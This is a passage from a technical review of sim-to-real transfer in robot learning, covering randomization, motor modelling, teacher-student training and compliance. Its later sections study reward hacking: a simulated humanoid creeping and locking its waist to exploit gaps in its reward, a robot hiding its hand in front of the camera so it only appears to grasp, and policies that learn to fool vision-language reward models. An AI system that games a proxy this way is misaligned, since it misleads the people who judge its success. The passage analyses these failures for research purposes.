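Very little of this evidence concerns long-term drift in a working robot. The "drift" in the RoboThink and dance experiments was an error that stayed constant within each rollout, and Hoeller and colleagues represented map drift with false bumps in a seven-second task. The endurance tests of touch sensors used real wear, but they lasted only hours or thousands of contacts, and no policy was in control. None of these experiments ran one policy on a physical robot while its sensors aged naturally and tracked both sensor error and task success.

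In October 2026, Shehata recorded a humanoid dancing for 9.7 minutes. The final training of its policy had not included persistent errors, and the robot finished about 1.5 metres behind its starting point. The same policy had drifted less three months earlier. Shehata suspects that the calibration of the joints and inertial sensor had changed, but has not isolated the cause.

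## Experiments with changed friction, contact and load

Researchers can test whether a remedy works by leaving it out of training and running the resulting policy on the same robot. They can also test how much physical change a policy tolerates by keeping the policy fixed and, for example, adding weight or swapping the surface. They have done both with real robots, though often with only 10 to 40 trials per condition.

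### Randomizing the physics of a puck

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. Their training repeated four steps:

1. At the start of a rollout, the simulator drew masses, damping, friction, table height and controller settings at random and kept them until the end. Puck friction ranged from 0.1 to 5, and the mass of each arm link from a quarter of its normal value to four times that value.
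2. At every time step, the simulator added fresh sensor noise and a fresh random delay, averaging between 1 and 8 milliseconds.
3. The policy lost a point for each step that the puck was away from the target.
4. After each batch of rollouts, the learning algorithm adjusted the policy. The whole process used about 100 million simulated steps.

The policy had a memory, so it could base its actions on how the puck had responded so far. During training, a second network estimated future reward and also received the true physical parameters. The robot didn't need this network after training.

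Peng and colleagues did little to calibrate the simulator. Given the same joint commands, the simulated and real arms moved along clearly different paths. The policy still brought the real puck within 7 centimetres of the target in 25 of 28 trials, close to its 91% success rate in simulation. They then trained further policies with one ingredient missing:

| Training | Success on the real robot |
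|---|---|
| everything randomized | 25 of 28 (89%) |
| link masses fixed | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| puck friction fixed | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| time between actions fixed | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| no sensor noise | 3 of 12 (25%) |

The last three drops are too large to be explained by chance variation between trials. But the paper's error margins reflect only the number of trials, not how much the results would vary if the training were repeated, so the order of the ingredients is uncertain.

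It is also unclear why sensor noise helped so much. A motion-capture system tracked the puck, so the real readings were probably accurate. The noise may have worked as Jakobi proposed for the Khepera robots, by preventing the policy from relying on details that exist only in the simulator.

In another test, the researchers stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which lowered its friction and made the contact softer and less regular. The policy succeeded in 91% of trials. The researchers don't report the number of trials, but it was about 50 if they calculated the error margin as they did elsewhere. This result is direct evidence that one policy can cope with a changed contact surface, but they didn't measure the friction before or after, so the size of the change is unknown.

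### A quadruped that transferred without randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) got the opposite result with Laikago, a four-legged robot. Their trotting and pacing policies, trained in a simulator with fixed physics, worked on the real robot. Earlier researchers had failed to transfer the same kinds of motion directly to the same robot model.

Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two design choices. One was the *gain* of the joint controllers, which determines how hard a motor pulls a joint towards its target:

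$$\tau = k_p(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $\tau$ is the torque, $q$ the joint angle and $\dot q$ its speed. If a foot hits the ground early and stops a joint 0.1 radians short of its target, a gain $k_p$ of 40 produces 4 newton-metres of torque and a gain of 160 produces 16, so a small timing error causes a large force when the joint is stiff. With $k_p = 40$, the gaits transferred. With $k_p = 160$, the robot moved stiffly, and its feet sometimes kicked backwards because they were still in the air at a point in the stride when they would have been on the ground in training.

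The other choice was to give the policy an estimate of the body's velocity. Without it, the robot drifted sideways and often fell. Randomizing mass, inertia, gain and delay during training fixed neither problem.

Randomization also slowed a trotting policy with the good design from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. Among the pacing policies without velocity feedback, it raised the longest tolerable delay from 12 to 38 milliseconds in simulation but halved the load the robot could carry, from 18 to 9 kilograms. The real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds, so it didn't need the extra tolerance.

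The team also increased each disturbance until the robot fell, in simulation and on hardware:

| Largest disturbance survived | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| added load | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that the policies transferred and tolerated large changes in conditions, but their table also shows that the simulator greatly overestimated some of the safety margins. For the pacing gait, the load limit in simulation was more than twice the real one. The team measured the real limits with only one policy per gait to avoid damaging the robot. A robot "survived" if it stayed upright for 10 seconds.

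"Without randomization" also needs some qualification, because the policies chose their actions with random variation during training, which exposed them to some disturbances. On the real robot, the team also smoothed the commands, updated them every 4 milliseconds instead of every 26, and added corrections by hand when the velocity estimate drifted.

### Reconciling the two results

Friction matters more for the puck than for the feet. Once the arm lets go, a puck moving at 0.5 metres per second slides about 13 centimetres at a friction coefficient of 0.1 and 2.5 centimetres at 0.5. With a tolerance of 7 centimetres, that difference determines whether the push succeeds. A trotting robot's feet are meant to grip the floor without sliding. If the sideways force on a foot never exceeds 30% of the force pressing it down, floors with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.9 produce the same motion. In Le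 Lidec and colleagues' comparison of contact solvers, differences likewise appeared only once the simulated feet slid.

Xie and colleagues reported no tests of floor friction because it had not caused them trouble in practice. Their result therefore doesn't extend to a slippery floor, where the foot would slide and the exact friction coefficient would matter.

Both studies found that randomizing timing during training helped. Fixing the time between actions, instead of randomizing it, was one of the most damaging changes to the puck policy. On Laikago, randomizing only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds, raised the longest delay the robot could handle from 17 to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on hardware.

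Randomization helps when a quantity is uncertain and the task is sensitive to it. It can't make up for a missing observation or a badly chosen gain, and it needlessly reduces performance when applied to quantities that are already well known. Xie and colleagues recommend first finding the sensitive quantities in simulation, then randomizing only those. This is sensible, but it can't reveal sensitivity to effects that the simulator lacks.

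Tests without randomization can also contain other changes. *Learning to Centralize Dual-Arm Assembly* describes a two-armed robot that inserts a peg into a hole with 2 millimetres of clearance. The researchers matched the simulator closely to the real set-up and left out randomization to test whether the policy could work without it. For safety, they then limited torque, speed and stiffness on the real robot, which widened the reality gap they were trying to measure.

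One version of Shehata's dancing humanoid, trained with randomized joint offsets of up to 0.05 radians, got worse, and Shehata replaced it with a version limited to 0.02. The replacement also had a wider range of motor gains and link masses and less frequent pushes, so too much randomization of the offsets may not have caused the decline. Randomization also corrupted motor settings in the project. The training software could write randomized values into the file that carried the policy to the robot, which then trembled, veered and fell, with no error message.

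### Measuring the motors

System identification narrows the uncertainty before training. Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, describe a typical procedure for a seven-joint arm:

1. Command each joint to swing back and forth at changing frequencies, and record its position and speed.
2. Send the same commands to the simulated arm, starting from the same joint angles.
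3. Add up the squared differences in position and speed.
4. Adjust the simulated controller gains, friction and motor inertia, and repeat until the difference stops shrinking.

The simulation also included the real arm's limit on how fast torque can change, 990 newton-metres per second. A 20 newton-metre change therefore takes about 20 milliseconds, whereas an idealised simulated motor would make it instantly.

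Such a recording contains only the arm's own motion, so it can't be used to estimate the friction between a peg and its hole. Marangola and colleagues therefore fitted the motor parameters and randomized the friction of the objects. The two methods work well together because randomization can cover the properties that are hard to measure.

A motor simulation needs to include the right physical effects as well as the right parameter values. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) explain that a spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, which leaves less current to produce torque. The current also takes time to build up. A policy trained on simulated motors without these effects can learn movements that are too aggressive or badly timed for real motors.

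*Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), from the ByteDance Seed laboratory, builds a motor model for a five-fingered hand in stages. The controller first calculates a torque from the position error. If the error is smaller than the play in the gears, the model sets the torque to zero. It then limits the torque according to speed:

$$|\tau| \le \tau_0\left(1-\frac{|\dot q|}{\dot q_{\max}}\right)$$

where $\tau_0$ is the torque at standstill and $\dot q_{\max}$ the highest speed without load. At half that speed, the motor can supply only half its standstill torque. Finally, the model multiplies the result by a random efficiency factor. The simulator draws new values for every motor at the start of each rollout, to represent wear and manufacturing differences.

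The hand also lacks torque sensors, so the researchers calibrated motor current against fingertip force, and simulated torque against simulated force, then scaled both to run from 0 to 1. The policies worked on the real hand without further training. The researchers attribute much of this success to the motor model, but their real-world comparison removed only sensor inputs, so the motor model's contribution is unknown.

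The clearest link between system identification and real success is still the earlier comparison of a robot's best- and worst-fitting simulators. The policy trained in the best-fitting simulator succeeded in 8 of 10 real grasps, while the one trained in the worst-fitting simulator succeeded in none. If the two policies were equally good, a gap that large would occur less than once in a thousand such comparisons. But ten trials of one policy don't show how much the results would change with a second training run.

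Engineers can also fit the simulator to recordings of the robot running the policy itself. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Biped Locomotion* (2019) notes that a two-legged robot running an early policy may fall so quickly that the recording holds too little information to improve the simulator.

### Learning the error that remains

When nobody knows which effect is missing, a network can learn a correction from real recordings. A *residual model* keeps the simulator and adds a learned term $g$ to its prediction:

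$$\hat s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t,a_t) + g(s_t,a_t)$$

A network that learns only the simulator's error can usually be trained on less data than one that learns the whole motion. Alternatively, a network that predicts torque from recent joint errors and speeds can replace just the motor model. Xie and colleagues mention that ANYmal's developers needed a learned motor model of this kind, while Laikago worked without one.

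ASAP, a method for humanoids from 2025, corrects the action instead of the predicted state. Its learned correction $\delta$ is called a *delta action*:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \delta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Engineers first train a policy in the ordinary simulator, run it on the real robot, and record the robot's states and actions. They then replay the recorded actions in simulation and train $\delta$ to change them so that the simulated robot follows the recorded motion. If a real knee is weaker than the simulated one, for example, $\delta$ learns to reduce the simulated knee's command. Next, they hold $\delta$ fixed and continue training the policy in the corrected simulator, where it learns to send larger commands to the weak knee. The real robot runs the new policy without $\delta$ because its knee is already weak.

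A delta action affects the simulated robot only through its motors, so it can imitate a weak or slow motor well but can't make the simulated floor softer. It may still produce joint movements like those on a softer floor over the recorded steps. The correction $\delta$ also reflects the floor, load and wear on the day of recording, so it could make the simulator less accurate when the robot carries a new payload.

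### Inferring friction during a rollout

In online adaptation, the robot does part of the system identification itself. *Rapid Motor Adaptation*, a 2021 method for four-legged robots, does this with two phases of training.

In the first phase, an encoder network compresses the simulator's true friction, load and motor strength into a short list of numbers. The walking policy receives this list along with the ordinary sensor readings, and reinforcement learning trains both networks. In the second phase, another network, the adaptation module, learns to predict the same list from the robot's recent observations and actions. The real robot runs the policy with the module's estimate in place of the encoder's list. It needs no rewards or further training, because the module only has to identify the kinds of conditions it was trained on in simulation.

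The module can do this because the same command has different results under different physics. The legs bend further than usual under a heavy load, and a joint lags behind its target when its motor is weak. On ice, a leg moves faster than expected while the body hardly accelerates.

Friction is harder to infer than load because a foot or fingertip that isn't slipping shows only a lower limit on the friction coefficient. A policy that relies on joint readings can therefore react only after a slip has begun.

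In the earlier grip example with a 1-kilogram object, the length of that delay determines how far the object slides. Two fingers press with 10.8 newtons each when the friction coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the object starts to slide. If the policy raises the grip to 15 newtons per finger after 0.1 seconds, the object stops after about 9 millimetres. If it needs 0.3 seconds, the object slides 8 centimetres and has probably left the hand.

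A policy can avoid the problem by keeping a larger safety margin, or by testing the surface with a gentle push before relying on it. Extra sensors also help. A camera might detect a wet floor, and some touch sensors can detect when the edge of the contact patch starts to slide while the centre still holds.

Peng and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that memory helps. On the real robot, the policy with a learned memory succeeded in 25 of 28 trials, compared with 14 of 20 for one that received the last eight observations and actions, and 8 of 12 for one that received only the current observation. Chance could explain these differences. The ByteDance researchers found a much larger effect from touch. Over ten trials in each condition, their robot hand turned a cube an average of 25.1 times in a row with full touch input and 1.1 times without any. That experiment didn't test adaptation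 to a change in friction.

### What a teacher can't pass on

Rapid Motor Adaptation is one form of teacher-student training. In the more common form, the student learns to copy the teacher's actions directly. Abuelsamen counts 23 papers that do this among 113 on learned hand control.

Copying a teacher causes trouble when the teacher acts on information the student can't get. Suppose a teacher receives the friction coefficient as an input and grips a 1-kilogram object with 6.1 newtons per finger when the coefficient is 0.8 and 12.3 newtons when it is 0.4. A student that can't distinguish the two surfaces will tend to learn the average, 9.2 newtons, and drop every slippery object. A policy trained directly on reward would learn to squeeze harder in both cases.

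Marangola and colleagues compared the two approaches on a real arm. The policies had the same network design, received the same camera images and joint readings, and used the same amount of computing. The researchers ran the peg and T-block tasks 30 times and the cube task 20 times per policy:

| Task | Training | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| insert a peg, 2 mm clearance | direct | 82.3% | 66.7% |
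| | teacher-student | 78.5% | 23.3% |
| push a T-shaped block into place | direct | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| | teacher-student | 93.6% | 30.0% |
| lift a cube | direct | 99.7% | 100% |
| | teacher-student | 96.4% | 100% |

Two policies with almost the same simulated score can therefore perform very differently on the robot. The researchers also tested the policies in simulation under conditions outside the training range, with objects up to four times as heavy, shifted cameras, new starting positions and sudden pushes. The teacher-student policies lost about 42% of their success rate and the directly trained policies lost 14%, which suggests that direct training made the policies less sensitive to change in general.

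The real-robot rates are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of three training runs, chosen by performance on the real robot. The policies also acted only on current observations, so the experiment doesn't test student policies that infer friction from their history.

The drops do not measure contact error either, because a change in the image-processing network can cause a drop that might be mistaken for an effect of friction. With the peg task and direct training unchanged, replacing that network reduced real success from 66.7% to 10% with one alternative and to 3.3% with another, although both still reached about 73% in simulation.

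### Letting the hardware give way

Mechanical compliance reduces the effect of a position error without changing the policy. Suppose a gripper comes down on a table that is 6 millimetres higher than expected. If the gripper and arm together have a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, they press on the table with 60 newtons. A spring that lowers the stiffness to 1 newton per millimetre reduces the force to 6 newtons, and the fingers can still close around the object.

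Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation*, compared a rigid and a compliant gripper on a real robot, using a policy trained in simulation with only a rigid gripper. With the table raised by 6 millimetres, the rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and the compliant one in 63.3%. Safety stops fell from 53.3% of attempts with the rigid gripper to 16.7% with the compliant one. These percentages are consistent with 30 attempts per gripper. If so, the reduction in safety stops is convincing, but the gain in lifts could still be partly due to chance.

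Compliance absorbs errors only within the spring's range of travel, and it doesn't add friction. It also makes the position of the fingertips less certain, which could hurt performance in a task that needs precision.

Software can make a robot compliant as well. The low gain on Laikago did this for walking, and Shehata's humanoid also dances with much softer leg joints than it uses for walking. *TDC* (2026) separates the directions in which a robot should yield from the stiffness and force it should use. To wipe a table, for example, an arm should yield perpendicular to the surface and keep to its path along the surface. The policy learns these directions in simulation because they depend mostly on geometry, which simulators represent well. An operator sets the stiffness and force on the robot because the right values depend on the real contact.

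### Slipping boxes and soft floors

*Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a real two-armed robot turned a large cardboard box about three axes and moved a bar, with 40 trials per task. Slipping was the most common cause of failure. Training had varied the box's friction coefficient between 0.8 and 1.2 and its mass between 0.5 and 3 kilograms.

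Dai and colleagues think the real friction was effectively lower because cardboard gives way under pressure and its edges round off, while the simulated box was rigid. They didn't measure either effect. If the real coefficient was 0.6, the box needed a third more force than at the bottom of the training range. If the main problem was the soft cardboard, a wider friction range might not have helped. Repeating the trials with a rigid box covered in the same cardboard would help separate the two explanations.

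Their method, PGDG, started from one human demonstration, tried many variations in simulation, and kept successful ones in which the box strayed from its path and the robot recovered. For the riskiest moments, it also searched for better actions. It didn't correct the contact model. In real trials of tipping the box forward, a policy trained on these recoveries succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 35% for a policy trained only on copies of the demonstration moved to new starting positions. Practice at recovering evidently helps the robot succeed despite slips. But the two sets of training data differed in several ways, and the team tested the separate parts of the method only in simulation.

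*Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026) describes a robot that pushes, tips and turns objects without grasping them. On one task, it succeeded in 22 of 25 real-world trials. The researchers suspect that visual tracking errors caused the three failures, but they didn't test this.

The dancing humanoid's falls on foam are a clearer case of an effect that training left out. Shehata varied the simulated floor's friction (from 0.3 to 1.2) and bounciness, but not its softness. A soft floor sinks under the edge of a foot, so the ankle tilts the foot instead of steadying the body, and no friction value reproduces this. Shehata doesn't report how many times the robot fell on foam. The obvious remedy is to train on floors of random softness, which Shehata has not yet tried.

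### Heavier hands, other surfaces and wear

In a small test of a changed payload, the same humanoid danced with new hands that weighed about 0.5 kilograms each, compared with 0.1 for the original ones. A policy trained without the extra weight finished the dance but looked unstable. Shehata then trained a version with 0.45 kilograms added to each wrist, which passed its one recorded trial. Later versions, trained without the added weight, danced for 9.7 minutes with the heavy hands on, but they performed edited choreography, so the effect of the load model can't be separated from the effect of the new choreography.

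*From Prediction to Action* (2026) tests a robot that arranges a flexible cable into a target shape. It uses soft, medium and stiff cables, each on both bare cork and smooth cloth, which is a better design for separating the effect of stiffness from that of the surface. Each method gets 60 rollouts, but only 10 for each combination of cable and surface, so a moderate difference on one combination could still be due to chance. The task also gives the robot time to correct mistakes, because it lets go after every action and looks at the whole cable before choosing the next.

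The chip packet, the foam and the heavier hands each introduced a sudden change that then stayed constant. None of these experiments tested a gripper pad wearing down or a floor becoming wet.

Gradual wear should in principle be easier to handle than a sudden change, such as stepping in a puddle, which gives the robot no warning. As a gripper pad gets smoother over thousands of grasps, the robot has many small slips to learn from, and a controller that counted them could tighten its grip in time. An adaptation module that uses only a short history can't keep such a count.

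## Audits and experiments on what rewards leave out

Most of the trials described so far counted a rollout as a success if the puck reached its target, the peg went in or the robot stayed on its feet. A robot can meet such a *success criterion* and still dent a box or strain a joint. Training discourages this damage only if the reward accounts for it.

### How engineers assemble a reward

Most robot rewards are weighted sums. At each step, the simulator computes several terms $r_i$, multiplies each by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results:

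$$r_t = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s_t, a_t)$$

Abuelsamen compared the reward terms in 21 published methods for in-hand reorientation, in which a robot hand turns an object without putting it down. Almost all the methods reward progress towards the target orientation or rotation. Four other terms each appear in about half of the methods: an effort penalty, a success bonus, a penalty on the object's speed and a penalty for dropping it. The shortest reward is a single point for success at the end of the rollout, and the longest have ten weighted terms.

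Such a sum can go wrong in several ways, which need different repairs. In the cup task they might look like this:

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| omitted cost | no term responds to force on the cup, so cracking it costs nothing | add a term or a limit |
| wrong weight | a force penalty exists, but the points for speed outweigh it | change the weight or the term's shape |
| false success | the bonus goes to any cup above shelf height, even one still in the gripper | change the success criterion |
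| faulty sensor | the force penalty relies on a worn fingertip that registers nothing below 6 newtons | repair or cross-check the sensor |

Tuning can't fix an omitted penalty, because there is no weight to tune. A wrong weight is usually easier to notice than a missing penalty. In RotateIt, one of the hand methods in Abuelsamen's survey, the policy learned only to hold the object still if a rotation penalty applied from the start, so the developers set the penalty's weight to zero at first and raised it gradually.

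False successes can get into published results. In a simulated handover task by Frau-Alfaro and colleagues, the often-quoted success rate of 94% includes rollouts in which the simulator failed to resolve a collision and the object passed through the giver's hand. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) cites an older case from a 2017 block-stacking experiment, where a robot rewarded for the height of a block's bottom face could earn the reward by flipping the block over.

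### Why randomization leaves an omission in place

Suppose the designers want a high task reward $R$ and a low cost $C$ for damage, but the reward proxy contains only $R$. Domain randomization then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J_R(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

over worlds $\xi$ with different friction, mass and sensor errors. $C$ appears in none of these worlds, so it doesn't appear in their average. Two policies that earn the same $R$ in every world are tied, even if one of them breaks everything it touches. Drawing more worlds doesn't help. Worst-case training doesn't either, because it looks for the world with the lowest $R$.

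Randomization may still reduce damage by accident, when rough behaviour also loses task reward in some of the simulated worlds. For example, a policy that swings its arm wildly might knock over a light cup, lose reward and learn to move more gently. But randomization can also increase damage, as the grip example shows.

Suppose a robot is trained in simulation to lift a 1-kilogram object with two fingers, and the simulator draws the friction coefficient $\mu$ uniformly from 0.2 to 0.8. The policy has no memory and squeezes equally hard every time. To hold the object even at $\mu = 0.2$, each finger has to press with 24.5 newtons. The simulated object is rigid and can't break, so every lift counts as a success. If the real object breaks at 20 newtons, the robot will crush every one it picks up, including those it could have held with 10 newtons.

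If the friction range had gone no lower than 0.4, the policy would have needed only 12.3 newtons per finger and broken nothing. The omission was already in the reward, but it became harmful when the engineers widened the range to make the policy more robust.

An effort penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. Suppose a lift earns 1 point and each newton of grip per finger costs a small amount. The best constant grip then depends on the weights:

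| Reward | Best grip per finger | Simulated lifts that succeed | Real objects that break |
|---|---|---|---|
| lift, minus 0.01 per newton | 24.5 N | 100% | all |
| lift, minus 0.03 per newton | 16.5 N | 84% | none |
| lift, minus 0.01 per newton, minus 0.1 if the grip reaches 20 N | just under 20 N | 92% | none |

The larger effort penalty protects this object by luck, because it does not depend on the object's breaking point. A policy trained with it would still crush an object that breaks at 15 newtons. The explicit breakage term works with a penalty as small as 0.03 points, but it lowers the success rate in simulation, so an engineer who compared only success rates would choose the policy that breaks everything.

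A policy with memory could infer the friction and squeeze gently when it is high. If the friction coefficient is below 0.245, no safe force can lift the object. The robot should then leave it alone or ask for help, but the first reward in the table still favours crushing it.

### Three failures in one simulated humanoid

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) documents faults of this kind in a 1.91-metre simulated humanoid that learned to walk, stand and lift a leg in 13,500 rounds of training on a laptop.

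The first fault concerned standing still. Engineers commonly reward a walking robot for matching a commanded speed $c$ with a Gaussian curve:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(v-c)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

When the command is zero and $\sigma$ is 0.5 metres per second, a robot that creeps along at 0.2 metres per second still gets 0.85 of the full point. The Gaussian is almost flat near zero, so a small drift $v$ lowers the reward by only about $v^2/\sigma^2$. Suppose creeping makes balancing a little easier and so adds $kv$ points elsewhere in the reward. At $v = 0$ the Gaussian has zero slope and the benefit has slope $k$, so some creeping raises the total reward for any positive $k$. With $k = 0.5$, the total is highest at about 6 centimetres per second, or almost 4 metres a minute.

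Bora's policy crept forward whenever the command was zero. The remedy was to subtract a penalty proportional to speed, $\lambda|v|$, from the reward during those commands. This changes the reward's slope at zero speed from $k$ to $k - \lambda$, so standing still earns more reward than moving slightly as long as $\lambda$ is larger than $k$. The penalty greatly reduced the drift, to between 1 and 4 centimetres per second, but that is still up to 2.4 metres a minute.

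The second fault was a missing penalty. Bora had removed the penalty on waist rotation for rough terrain because it came from a configuration for a robot that turns with its hips. The waist then turned to its 45° limit and stayed there for every step. If a joint has no reward term of its own, even a slight advantage to turning it one way pushes it to its limit. The faulty policy still had better training results than the corrected one, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of rollouts against 5.3%. The reward totals aren't comparable because they contain different terms, but the fall rates would have misled anyone who relied on them. A real robot with its waist at the limit couldn't turn any further in that direction, and the motor might overheat.

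A small penalty moves the joint off its limit but may not return it to the middle. If turning the waist earns 0.1 points per radian and the penalty is $w$ times the squared angle, the total reward is highest at $0.1/(2w)$ radians, which is 29° for $w = 0.1$ and 3° for $w = 1$. Bora eventually gave the policy a target angle for the waist and rewarded it for reaching the target.

The third fault was in the *curriculum*, a schedule that makes the task harder once the policy passes a test. The robot was learning to stand on one leg and lift the other. The test, or gate, was that the joint error, averaged over ten joints and the whole movement, stayed below 0.25 radians. If one joint misses its target by $e$ for a share $\rho$ of the movement, and the other errors are negligible, the average is

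$$\bar e = \frac{\rho\, e}{10}$$

The hip of the lifting leg missed its target by 59° (1.03 radians) for roughly 30% of the movement, but this added only 0.03 radians to the average error. The hip error alone would have failed the gate only if it had exceeded 8 radians, more than a full turn. The gate therefore raised the difficulty all seven times, while the robot kept both feet on the ground. A rule against falling wouldn't have helped, since a robot with both feet down rarely falls.

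Bora replaced the average error with the largest error of any joint the movement uses, and added a check that the lifted foot reaches a minimum height while carrying less than 1 newton. The force condition matters because an earlier measure of foot height had given 61 to 69% of the target when the foot never left the floor, as random variation in the training actions had tipped it onto its toe. Without that variation, the policy didn't lift the foot at all.

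The leg lift also had a problem that no reward could solve. The pose that the policy had to imitate put the robot's centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so the robot would have toppled. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting positions and the exploration before correcting the pose itself.

All of these results come from one simulated robot and one training seed, in stages that each continued from the last, so they can't show how common such faults are. A separate bias in the push tests affected the measured robustness but not the training. The algebra is more general and applies to any reward with the same Gaussian term or any gate that averages over joints.

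### What published rewards contain

Of the 21 methods for in-hand reorientation in Abuelsamen's audit, only three reward a quantity that describes contact between the hand and the object. One scores good and bad fingertip contacts, another scores the margin before the fingers slip, and the third scores how closely the hand follows a commanded grasp force. A fourth method only penalises contact between the object and the table.

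None of the 21 penalises overlap between hand and object in the policy's reward. One penalises it earlier, while preparing the reference movements that the policy will imitate. A policy can therefore push a simulated finger into the object without being penalised, so training can exploit the simulator's contact errors.

The audit covers only rewards, so it doesn't show that these policies damage objects. Some may handle objects gently because of an effort penalty or a limit in the motor controller.

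The reward printed in a paper may also differ from the one in its code. Among 63 papers with readable code, Abuelsamen lists eight whose code contradicts the paper. Abuelsamen describes all eight as stating a different training objective, but only five of the mismatches concern the reward. The other three concern the size of the observation, the number of parallel simulations and a random disturbance force.

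The clearest case is PhysHOI, a method for imitating human movements with objects, whose released code leaves the object's rotation out of the reward. The paper gives rotation error a positive weight, but the code sets that error to zero. Success in the paper depends only on position, so an attempt could still count as a success if the object ended up the wrong way round.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the published results are wrong, because researchers often tidy or extend their code after publication, and some differences are typing errors. Abuelsamen wrote to the researchers behind every paper on the list. The first author of PianoMime, a piano-playing method, confirmed that the code was right and the paper's description was imprecise.

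Language models now write some rewards. In Eureka, the model writes the reward as code, tests it in simulation and revises it. One of its rewards had a correlation of −0.26 with the human-written version and still scored 1.45 on a scale where the human version scores 1, so a reward isn't necessarily worse for differing from a human-written one. Eureka's successor, DrEureka (2024), put safety instructions in the prompt, such as turning a cube at about 0.25 radians per second and penalizing fingers that leave their starting pose. A prompt can mention a harm that engineers would have forgotten to code, but somebody still has to check that the resulting reward covers it. Nobody outside the project can do this for DrEureka's robot hand, because the public code doesn't contain that reward.

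### Detours copied from demonstrations

Behaviour cloning has no reward, but its training score also leaves out the quality of the demonstrations, because it treats everything the demonstrator did as correct. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* studied robot arms that learned to move a block with one arm and then the other. The researchers trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours like those operators make when the video lags or an arm nears its limit.

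| | No detour recordings | 80% detour recordings |
|---|---|---|
| wrist path in the demonstrations | 0.83 m | 1.04 m |
| wrist path of the policy | 0.94 m | 1.13 m |
| time the policy took | 25.3 s | 32.6 s |

The policies kept about 90% of the extra path length but only about 45% of the extra jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. Cloning therefore smoothed the movements but mostly preserved the detours. The robot also took 29% longer, which a success rate doesn't measure. The experiment covers one task and one policy model, so the percentages may not carry over to others.

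Discarding demonstrations with long paths is not a reliable remedy, because path length is also a proxy. In another experiment from the same paper, a block lay outside the robot's initial view and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand. Policies chose the correct hand in 53% of trials when trained on demonstrations in which the operators reached straight for the block, and in 100% when the operators first made the robot lean over and look. A filter that preferred short paths would discard the demonstrations with the extra look, which made the correct choice possible.

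### Policies that exploit learned judges

Engineers can train a network to judge success from camera images instead of writing a reward formula. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots from people's choices between short video clips. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, many of which involve exploited rewards. Such anecdotes show that the problem occurs, but they don't establish how often.

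Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, now do much of this judging and make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, gave the top score of 5 to a rollout that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of clearly placed on it. The model gave only 2 to a rollout in which the robot had opened the drawer as instructed.

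Training can make occasional mistakes routine. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg using only rewards from a vision-language model. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

A real rise in success can also hide the problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a policy to open the middle drawer, using a reward model called Robometer. In simulation, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points as a share of rollouts. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within chance variation. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced the same pattern as Robometer.

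The researchers then ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row:

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| fine-tuned with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| fine-tuned with the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer's rate of wrong-drawer failures was about 4 to 25 points higher than that of the policy in the last row (95% confidence interval). This is unusually direct evidence that a flaw in a reward carries over from simulation to a physical robot.

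The explanation lies in what training compares. Luo and colleagues treat it as maximising reward with a penalty for departing from the original policy. In the ideal case, this multiplies the probability $p_0$ of each possible rollout $\tau$ by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$p(\tau) \propto p_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

A small $\beta$ means strong training. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all rollouts together 0.32. Most failures barely moved a drawer and scored far lower. Opening the wrong drawer therefore scored well above the usual result and only slightly below a success.

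Before training, 17% of rollouts were successes, 14% were wrong-drawer failures and 69% were other failures. A simplified calculation gives every rollout the average score of its group, which is about 0.18 for the other failures. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula raises successes to 30% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%. After training, the measured shares were about 27% for successes and 25% for wrong-drawer failures.

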